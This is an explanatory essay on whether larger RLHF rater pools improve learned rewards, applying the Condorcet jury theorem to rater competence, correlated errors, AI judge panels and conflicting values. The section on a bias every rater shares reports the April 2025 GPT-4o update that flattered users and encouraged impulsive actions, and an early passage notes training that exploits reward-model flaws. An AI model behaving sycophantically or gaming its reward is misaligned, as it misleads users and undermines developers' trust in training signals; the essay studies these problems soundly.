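# Does a larger rater pool improve a learned reward? The Condorcet jury theorem and its limits when raters hold different values

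## What does the jury theorem say, and what has it to do with raters?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' own outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Nobody can write down a general rule that separates good answers from bad ones, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. Raters are the people who make these judgements, also called annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. A model's rater pool is everyone whose judgements are used to train it.

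The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785, in a book on the probability that majority decisions are correct. The theorem gives conditions under which a large group, voting on a question with a right answer, finds that answer more often than a small group or a single person. For raters, it suggests that a larger pool gives a more accurate measure of what a good response is. This inference depends above all on the assumption that there is a single better response for raters to be right or wrong about.

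### How a model learns from comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set the usual pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers to prompts (the text a user types), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, they trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

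A ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, so the basic unit of data is one prompt, two responses, and a judgement that one response is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that such facts change, and the rater preferred this second answer.

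To turn such judgements into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88%. The chance never reaches 100%, however large the lead. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out.

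Nobody observes $r$ directly. Developers adjust the reward model's parameters $\theta$ until the judgements they collected come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the rater chose and $y^-$ the one that the rater passed over. In words: take each judgement and see how far the chosen response outscores the other. A lead of 2 costs only 0.13, a tie costs 0.69, and a chosen response that trails by 2 costs 2.13. Now suppose that ten raters judge the same pair and split six to four. Taking that pair by itself, the loss is lowest where $\sigma$ of the difference equals 0.6, which is a lead of 0.405. A divided vote comes out as a small lead.

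In the last stage, developers train the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible, where $\pi$ stands for its probabilities of giving each response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the model it started from:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without that penalty, training can push the model towards outputs that exploit flaws in the reward model without being any better.

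Even with the penalty, a small lead in reward can become a large lead in probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats reward learning as a kind of voting, gives the solution for the idealised case in which training reaches the exact optimum. In the notation above, each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the lead of 0.405 from a six-to-four split multiplies the odds of the favoured response against its rival by nearly 60, so it matters a good deal what the six and the four disagreed about.

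### Condorcet's theorem

An odd number $n$ of people vote on two options, one of which is correct whatever the voters do. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability $p$, the voter's competence, and $p$ is greater than one half. The votes are independent: learning that one voter got it right gives no information about whether another did. The majority is correct when more than half of the votes are, so its probability of being correct is

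$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right. With three voters and $p = 0.6$, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$ and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$, which makes 0.648 in all. Larger groups do better still:

| Competence of each voter | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
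|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem's two conclusions: $P_n$ rises with $n$, and it tends to 1 as $n$ grows without limit.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. If each voter is independently correct with probability $p = 0.6$, the share of correct votes settles near 0.6 as the number of voters $n$ grows, just as the share of heads does over many tosses of a biased coin. The standard deviation of this share, roughly its typical distance from $p$, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 0.15 for 11 voters and 0.05 for 101. The majority is wrong only if the share falls below 0.5. A drop that large is common with 11 voters, but it is about two standard deviations with 101 and more than six with 1,001.

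That the probability rises at every step takes a separate argument. Add two voters to a group of $n = 2m+1$. They can overturn the result only if it hung on a single vote. Either the correct side was one vote short and both newcomers vote correctly, or it was one vote ahead and both vote wrongly. Subtracting the chance of the harmful reversal from the chance of the helpful one gives

$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\big(p(1-p)\big)^{m+1}(2p-1),$$

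which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds one half. Below one half the sign flips and extra voters do harm, and if voters tend to err together the formula no longer applies at all.

### Raters as jurors

Condorcet's own work is closer to chatbot rating than the word "jury" suggests. In *The French Connection*, Barnett translates passages in which Condorcet breaks an election down into head-to-head comparisons. In one example, 60 voters choose among three candidates, and they vote 35 to 25 for "B is better than A", 37 to 23 for "C is better than A", and 41 to 19 for "C is better than B". Condorcet treated each proposition as either true or false, with "better" meaning better for the common good, and asked how probable it was that the majority was right. A rater who marks one response as better than another is voting on a proposition of the same form.

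We can apply the theorem to raters by treating each rater as a juror and the better response as the correct verdict. Then $p$ is the chance that a rater picks the better response, and a rater who picks the other one has made an error. The Bradley–Terry model fits this reading because it gives every rater the same chance, above one half, of choosing the response with the higher true score. If the true lead is 0.405, for example, each rater is one of Condorcet's voters with $p = 0.6$. Halpern and colleagues likewise say that the standard methods treat raters as interchangeable and conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth.

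Some researchers have appealed to the idea openly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let crowdworkers largely follow their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return on investment as a smaller dataset with more checking. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) applied the same idea to robot locomotion. In its exploratory experiments, agents trained on pooled preferences outperformed agents trained on any one person's, especially where some people made many more errors than others. This is encouraging for pooling, but the result concerns raters who differ in how often they make errors, not in their values.

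Whether the analogy holds depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three. Raters may supply evidence about some fact, and Coyne invokes Condorcet here because more raters typically make the evidence stronger. They may also extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for, which is how Coyne reads the InstructGPT work. This role also has a correct answer, though only in the modest sense of what the developers would have chosen. Finally, raters may have authority as representatives of a population whose members are entitled to a say, in which case their votes need not be guesses at a correct answer.

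The jury theorem fits the question about the president of South Africa. It fits less well when someone asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, and raters compare a response that puts the parent's wishes first with one that gives more weight to the asker's own life. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the first response, 40% prefer the second, and no amount of reflection would change anyone's mind. If we draw 101 raters at random from this population, the majority will favour the first response with probability 0.98, as before and by the same formula. But 0.98 is now the probability that the majority of the sample matches the majority of the population, not the probability that the majority is right. The reward model still learns the same lead of 0.405 as it did from raters who were making mistakes.

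In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption of all such theorems. They add that a question's wording can determine whether the assumption applies. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union elicits their wishes, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" elicits a judgement that could be mistaken. Rating instructions vary in the same way. In a passage translated by Barnett, Condorcet supposes that societies first adopted majority rule to keep the peace, with the will of the few giving way to the will of the many, rather than to avoid error. The question for rater pools is whether adding raters reduces error or settles whose will prevails. If there is no common verdict to find, it is unclear what the extra raters make more accurate.

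### What "more raters" can mean

In the theorem, $n$ is the number of people who vote on one question. A rating project has many questions, and "more raters" can mean quite different ways of spending the project's money.

The way to enlarge a rater pool that most resembles a jury is to have more people judge each pair. Many developers then keep only the majority's choice and discard the split, which is exactly Condorcet's procedure. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) puts the conventional number at three to five labels per item and tests whether that is enough. The study divided a fixed budget of judgements between the number of items and the number of raters per item, to distinguish two models reliably on a test set. On every dataset, at least one measure of performance needed no more than 1,000 judgements in total, but the smallest sufficient budget almost always included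 more than ten raters per item. Measures that use the whole distribution of responses gained most from the extra raters.

A project can also spread more raters over more items, with each new person judging new pairs. No pair then receives a vote in the ordinary sense, but the raters still act as a jury on the reward model's parameters. In the simplest case that Liu and colleagues discuss, the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, and all the comparisons together determine the weights. Suppose one feature measures how heavily a response hedges. If a thousand raters each judge a different pair, every judgement between responses that differ in hedging helps determine that feature's weight, so the raters form a jury on hedging.

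Evidence from model testing favours spreading ratings over more items for some purposes. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that studies with one rating on each of $n$ documents gave consistently more stable results than studies with two ratings on each of $n/2$. This need not contradict Pandita and colleagues, because a stable ranking of systems requires covering many documents, while measuring how much people disagree about an item requires many ratings of that item. Both results concern model testing, and neither directly shows how best to train a reward.

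Finally, a project can collect more judgements from each rater, which enlarges the dataset but not the pool. This is common. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues used. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a more recent reward model, fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week over about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total and more than 4,000 each. A rater's slips of attention may cancel out over 4,000 judgements, but a fondness for long answers will not, because the same person brings it to every pair. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter, again for testing. When the researchers took account of each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on a set of chatbot conversations rated for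 safety, and from 9 to 20 on a set of social media comments rated for toxicity.

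## When does adding raters make a learned reward more accurate?

The case for a large pool is strongest when one response in each pair is better, the same one for every rater, and raters disagree only because they make mistakes. A project then needs more judgements than it would if raters made no mistakes. But if raters are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently, enough judgements will bring the learned reward as close to the true reward as anyone likes.

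### How fast the error shrinks

Take a single pair with a true lead of 0.405, so that each rater picks the better response with probability $p = 0.6$. After $N$ independent judgements, the share of raters who chose it has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The reward model converts a share $s$ into a lead through $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, and the slope of that function at $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$. Multiplying the two gives the typical error of the estimated lead:

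$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With $p = 0.6$, the error is 0.20 after 100 judgements, half the size of the lead, and 0.02 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many judgements.

The same rate holds when a reward model learns from many different pairs. In the linear case, where the score is a weighted sum of features, let $z_i$ be the difference between the two responses' features in comparison $i$. That comparison adds $p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top$ to the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. These contributions add up, so the information grows in proportion to $N$ and the errors in the weights shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$. This requires every feature that matters to differ between the responses in at least some pairs. For example, if all the responses hedge equally, adding raters won't improve the estimate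 of the weight on hedging.

The estimate is also consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the data grow. For each pair, the expected logistic loss is lowest exactly when the predicted chance of choosing a response equals the true chance. The true weights therefore minimise the expected loss, and with enough data the average loss comes close to the expected loss. The method works only if raters sometimes make mistakes. If every rater always chose the better response, the loss would keep falling as the estimated leads grew towards infinity, and we could learn the order of the responses but not the distances between them.

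### An experiment with a third of the labels wrong

A more accurate reward matters only if it leads to better responses. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much responses improve with more comparisons. To have a true reward to check against, they replaced human raters with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They formed 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. To test a small model, they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, selected the response the model scored highest in samples of various sizes, and looked up the true reward of the selected responses.

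In one version of the experiment, the researchers always labeled the response with the higher true score as better. In another, they sampled each label using Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels favored the response with the lower true score, so the average competence, in Condorcet's terms, was about 66%.

With or without label noise, the best true reward that a model achieved rose roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For the next size up, it accounted for 98.9% and 96.3%. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more data before the pattern becomes clear. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise lowered the reward.

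The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so half of the fitted curve's improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons arrives by about 10,000. The curve has this shape because choosing a good response resembles picking the best of many random draws. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, so even a perfect reading of the data can only find the best of those, and returns still diminish steeply as $M$ grows.

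The experiment is a fair test of the favourable case, but it tests little else. It has one true reward by construction, and the random flips are independent and follow the model that the loss assumes. Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work. They also cite a warning from Zhu and colleagues, who in 2023 gave the first bounds on how many comparisons this kind of training needs. The warning is that a language model trained on the plain estimate can fail even though the estimate converges, because training may favour responses that the comparisons hardly cover. Adding raters for the same narrow set of prompts would not fix this problem.

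### More labels or more items?

Long before RLHF, crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk made labels cheap but unreliable, so researchers asked several people to label each item and took the majority answer. Pandita and colleagues trace the habit of collecting three to five labels per item to a 2008 paper by Snow and colleagues. Whether five labels are enough depends on how accurate raters are at the task. Under Condorcet's assumptions, five raters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time, while five who are each right 60% of the time do so only 68% of the time.

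Majority voting gives every rater equal weight, even though some are better than others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight raters by reliability without an answer key. Their method starts with the majority labels, estimates each rater's error rates against them, recomputes the labels with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats until the results stop changing. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *OpinionRank*, compared two later weighting methods with majority voting in a simulation where roughly one rater in six was wrong more often than right. Both methods did considerably better than majority voting and passed 99% accuracy as the number of raters grew. These results give some support to Bai and colleagues' hope that a crowd could make up for light checking, provided that most raters are right more often than wrong and make their errors independently.

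With a fixed budget, having more raters per item means labelling fewer items. For training with a shared truth, the Fisher information above implies that it is better to label more items. A second judgement of the same pair adds exactly as much information as a judgement of a new pair with the same feature differences, but the items in a new pair can also differ in features on which the old pair matched.

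For testing a model, the answer depends on what the test measures. Suppose the aim is an average score over $N$ items with $K$ raters each. If $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance between items and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between raters on one item, then with a total budget of $B = NK$ judgements the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{NK} = \frac{K\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2}{B},$$

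which is smallest when $K = 1$. Now suppose instead that the aim is to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers, item by item. With five raters on an evenly divided item, the observed share is typically off by 0.22, and with 100 raters by 0.05. Such errors don't cancel across items, because a distance is never negative, so only more raters per item will remove them.

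Simulations support this. Pandita and colleagues fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings, created one artificial model that answered as people do and another with added noise, and checked how reliably a test could tell them apart. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a Google Research article on this work, compares the choice between more items and more raters per item to reviewing a restaurant: 1,000 people can try one meal each, or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals. It recommends more items for checking a model against the majority vote, and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible than collecting fewer.

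The advice to collect dozens of ratings per item applies mainly when the spread of opinion is itself of interest. If raters disagree only because of error, measuring the exact distribution of their ratings is rarely worth the cost.

### Raters who differ in competence

Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally competent, but real raters differ. Dawson and Polikar list the main extensions of his theorem. Owen, Grofman and Feld showed that the majority's probability of being right still approaches 1 as voters are added, provided average competence exceeds one half, however much individuals vary around that average. List and Goodin extended the result to $k$ options, where average competence needs to exceed only $1/k$.

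The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these extensions preserve Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups but not the claim that adding raters always helps. Take one rater who is right 90% of the time and add two who are right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker raters can outvote the strong one. It would take about 40 of the weaker raters, voting without the strong one, to match that rater's accuracy.

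Weighting the votes fixes this when competence is known. By Bayes' rule, the best weight for a rater with competence $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.20 for the strong rater and 0.405 for each of the weaker ones. With these weights, six weaker raters would have to agree to overrule the strong one, and an extra rater can never make the result worse. Recruiting raters at random also makes larger pools more accurate again. If each rater is a fresh draw from a population whose average competence is 0.6, then each vote on a given pair is right with probability 0.6, and Condorcet's original theorem applies. Adding raters does harm when the best are hired first and weaker ones are then added at equal weight.

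Careless raters damage a learned reward differently, by shrinking the better response's lead. Suppose half the pool guesses at random while the other half picks the better response 60% of the time. The overall share picking it falls to 55%, and its lead falls from 0.405 to 0.20. More raters will measure this smaller lead very precisely but won't restore the original one. The better response still scores higher, so a majority vote in a large pool is still right, but language model training responds to the size of the lead. With the penalty strength $\tau = 0.1$ used earlier, training multiplies the odds of the better response by about 7 instead of nearly 60.

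When competence is below one half, adding raters can make the majority much less accurate. If each rater is right with probability 0.4, a single rater is right 40% of the time, but the majority of 101 raters is right only about 2% of the time. This is the same as the chance that the majority would be wrong if each rater had competence 0.6. Raters needn't be foolish to do this badly, since they might be comparing two pieces of code where the faulty one is tidier, or two medical answers where the wrong one sounds more assured.

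Raters can have good average accuracy even when there are many pairs of this sort. Suppose that raters have competence 0.6 on 80% of pairs and 0.4 on the remaining 20%, which are misleading. One rater is then right 56% of the time, a majority of 11 raters 65% and a majority of 101 raters 79%. Accuracy never passes 80%, because a very large pool gets all the straightforward pairs right and all the misleading ones wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a revised theorem in which larger groups likewise do better but approach a limit below certainty. It describes this result as more plausible than Condorcet's infallible crowd, which it calls untenable.

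### Raters who make the same mistakes

Misleading pairs also break the assumption of independence. If one rater gets a pair wrong, it is more likely that the pair is misleading and that other raters got it wrong too, even if they never spoke to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who run separate tests on one patient, whose physiology may distort every result. Raters who never meet may still have read the same instructions, passed the same screening test and learned the same habits of thought.

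A short calculation shows how much this costs. Score each vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, let $v$ be the variance of one such score, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of any two raters. The variance of the average over $n$ raters has $n$ terms of size $v$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of size $\rho v$, all divided by $n^2$:

$$\frac{nv + n(n-1)\rho v}{n^2} = \frac{v}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

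A pool of $m$ independent raters would have variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$ and never passes it.

| Correlation between raters | 10 raters | 100 raters | 1,000 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
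| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between raters, the thousandth rater adds almost nothing, and no pool, however large, is more informative than ten independent raters.

The same formula also gives perhaps the best argument for a larger pool. Suppose that raters are independent of one another, but that the errors in any two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05 because each rater has consistent habits. If 20 raters make 4,000 judgements each, the 80,000 judgements carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. If 2,000 raters make 40 each, the same total carries about as much as 27,000. The figure of 0.05 is only an illustration, but any positive correlation favours spreading the judgements over more raters, and many real projects rely on a few very busy ones. How items are divided among raters also matters. *Improving Reproducibility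 in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* reports that giving separate batches of items to separate sets of raters increases the overall variance, so a reliable test needs a larger budget.

### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' outputs, sometimes in panels, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. On the main task, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each already labelled by 100 people, and counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority.

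The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and by the formula, adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

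Two other similar datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. In the test closest to reward learning, the judges chose the better of two responses. The nine judges provided 1.99 effective votes, and their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, because models from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. More sophisticated ways of combining votes also helped little. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on the main task, and the best stable method on any dataset closed 11% of the gap to independent voting. These methods treat agreement as a sign of reliability, which is wrong when judges agree because they share a mistake.

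People did better than the models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. If that correlation held for larger groups, a human pool of any size would be worth at most somewhere between 6 and 12 independent votes. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each item's overall results instead of following particular people, so it captures only the correlation that comes from some items dividing people far more than others. Kohli also concedes that on the most divisive items the human majority may reflect a common preference and not a correct answer, in which case some of the "errors" aren't errors. Still, the models' correlation was high even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity can't explain most of it.

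### A bias that every rater shares

Correlated mistakes that vary from pair to pair limit how much adding raters helps, but a bias in the same direction on every pair makes the learned reward wrong however many raters there are. Suppose that raters choose as if the score were $r(x,y) + b\,a(x,y)$, where $r$ is the true reward, $a$ measures how much a response flatters the user, and $b$ is the extra credit that raters give for flattery. The learned reward then converges to $r + ba$. The random error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a larger pool gives a more precise estimate of $r + ba$, not of $r$. If an honest answer's true reward is 0.405 higher than its rival's but flattery adds 0.81 to the rival's score, each rater picks the honest answer with probability 0.4, and a majority of 101 raters will almost always choose the flattering one.

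*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could give raters a shared bias. Raters under prolonged stress might come to prefer emotionally validating responses. If many raters work under similar strain, their judgments would shift in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that shift even if their other errors were independent. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The evidence is firmer for flattery. The paper cites Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

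OpenAI may have met this problem on a large scale. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the user ratings had probably made the flattery worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

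In a trial before the release, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable numbers and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. If users shared a taste for flattery, a larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident without making the result more accurate. A handful of experienced testers judged the model better than the users did.

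OpenAI's account doesn't settle the matter, because the company called it an early assessment and named changes to memory and to the freshness of the data as possible contributors alongside the ratings. It also didn't disclose how many users' ratings went into training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the pool could have been very large. In that statement, OpenAI also blamed too much weight on short-term feedback, which implies that people's immediate ratings differed from what they would value over time.

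That last point affects whether the ratings were mistaken. A user who gave a thumbs-up to lavish praise for a business plan, then lost money on it and wished that ChatGPT had pointed out the flaws, made an error by their own standards. More ratings of the same kind would have repeated the error, while better information or a later rating could have corrected it. A second user who knew the flaws, wanted encouragement and never regretted asking for it made no mistake, and neither did a third who wanted blunt criticism of a similar plan. More competent or more independent raters can't settle whether the reward should favour the second user or the third, because no single answer is right for both.

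## What does a larger pool converge to when raters hold different values?

Suppose 70% of the people who might rate answers about business plans want blunt criticism, 30% want encouragement, and none of them would change their minds on reflection. Each rater picks the kind of answer they want with probability 0.8, and otherwise picks the other kind by mistake, through haste or misreading.

Write $m$ for the minority's share of the judgements and $q$ for the probability that a rater reports their own group's preference. A rater drawn at random backs the majority's answer with probability

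$$s = (1-m)\,q + m\,(1-q).$$

The first term is the share of raters who belong to the majority and report what they want, and the second is the share who belong to the minority and choose the majority's preferred answer by mistake. Here $s = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62$. If we use 0.62 in place of competence in Condorcet's formula, the majority vote of 101 raters favours the blunt answer about 99% of the time. The theorem's arithmetic still holds, but a "correct" verdict is now the one the larger group prefers.

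The formula is equivalent to $s - \tfrac12 = (1-2m)(q-\tfrac12)$, so the vote gets closer as people divide more evenly. If the minority's share were 45%, $s$ would be 0.53, and 101 raters would return the majority's answer only 73% of the time. It would take about 1,000 raters to reach 97%.

When 62% of judgements favour one answer, the reward model gives that answer a lead of 0.49, with a standard error of only 0.02 after 10,000 judgements. Even perfect raters would raise the share only to 70%, a lead of 0.85, because three in ten of them want the other answer. If the raters were all judging the same truth, more care would push the share towards 100%. With different values, the pool converges to a population-weighted aggregate, in which each group counts according to its share of the judgements.

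That share depends on who does the rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms students who need the money. Collecting feedback from ten times as many customers of the same kind would only make the company more certain of the same result.

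### When the larger group loses

The political scientist Nicholas Miller extended the jury theorem to conflicting interests in a 1986 book chapter, *Information, Electorates, and Democracy*. Miller (1994) restates the argument to answer the objection that jury theorems are irrelevant to politics, where no choice is correct for everybody. He lets a choice be correct for one voter and incorrect for another. A voter's true interest is the preference they would have if fully informed, and their competence is the probability that they vote for it. An election result is correct if the same side would have won if everyone had been fully informed.

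If the two groups are equally competent, the probability that the majority's side wins approaches 1 as the electorate grows. Miller adds that the electorate must reach a minimum size to do better than its average member. With the numbers above, that size is 13. A smaller pool returns the majority's answer less often than a single member of the majority, who would report it 80% of the time.

Unequal competence can reverse the result. Let $q_1$ be the competence of the majority and $q_2$ that of the minority, both above one half. The majority's side gets more than half of the expected vote only if

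$$\frac{1-m}{m} > \frac{q_2 - \tfrac12}{q_1 - \tfrac12}.$$

In words, the majority's advantage in numbers must exceed the minority's advantage in competence, measured from one half.

Suppose raters compare a dry but accurate answer with a friendly one that contains a subtle error. Sixty per cent of them care most about accuracy, but the error is hard to spot, so they choose the accurate answer with probability only 0.55. The other 40% care most about tone, which is easy to judge, and they choose the friendly answer with probability 0.9. A randomly chosen rater would therefore choose the accurate answer with probability $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.37$, but a majority of 101 raters would choose it only about 0.3% of the time. The raters who care most about accuracy outnumber the others by 1.5 to 1, but Miller's condition would require 8 to 1.

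Adding raters only makes this worse. Giving them time to check facts would help, since the accurate answer wins a large vote once the first group's competence passes about 0.77. Miller found less of this problem in American elections. He used survey data from 1984 and 1988 to compare simulated referendums on political issues with simulated elections between candidates who took positions on those issues, and the results seldom differed much. But voters hear about candidates for months, while a rater may spend only minutes on a pair of answers.

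Later work shows that majorities can also fail when voters would all want the same option in some circumstances but would disagree in others. In *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Odora (2024) studies voters who don't know which circumstances hold, though each has a private hint, and identifies conditions under which the chance of a correct majority decision does not approach 1.

Suppose raters compare two answers about a food supplement, one cautious and one relaxed. 20% of raters always prefer the cautious answer, 30% always prefer the relaxed one, and the remaining 50% prefer the cautious one only if the supplement is dangerous. The supplement is safe, so 80% would choose the relaxed answer if they knew. But after some alarming news, 70% of this last group believe it is dangerous. The cautious answer then gets $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.55$ of the votes, and a large pool will almost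 certainly choose it.

*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) defines the informed majority decision as the choice most people would make if they knew the facts. It shows that people who vote according to their private information can fail to reach this decision when that information is biased toward one option. Voters who anticipate one another's votes and can coordinate reach it as their number grows. That second result is of little help in reward learning, because raters usually judge pairs alone and have no stake in the outcome.

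### From one pair to many responses

With two responses, the one that wins more votes gets the higher score. But a language model can write thousands of responses to a prompt, and the reward model has to score them all on one scale. If raters hold different values, there may be no set of scores that matches all their votes. Even if the votes within each group of raters follow a Bradley–Terry model, the combined votes may not.

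Developers fit the scores anyway, and theorists have worked out what ranking results. Fix a prompt and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws the responses to compare. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to $z$. The Borda score of a response is its average probability of winning against a random alternative:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

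The Borda score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet who proposed a voting rule based on such scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score, Bradley–Terry learning ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores.

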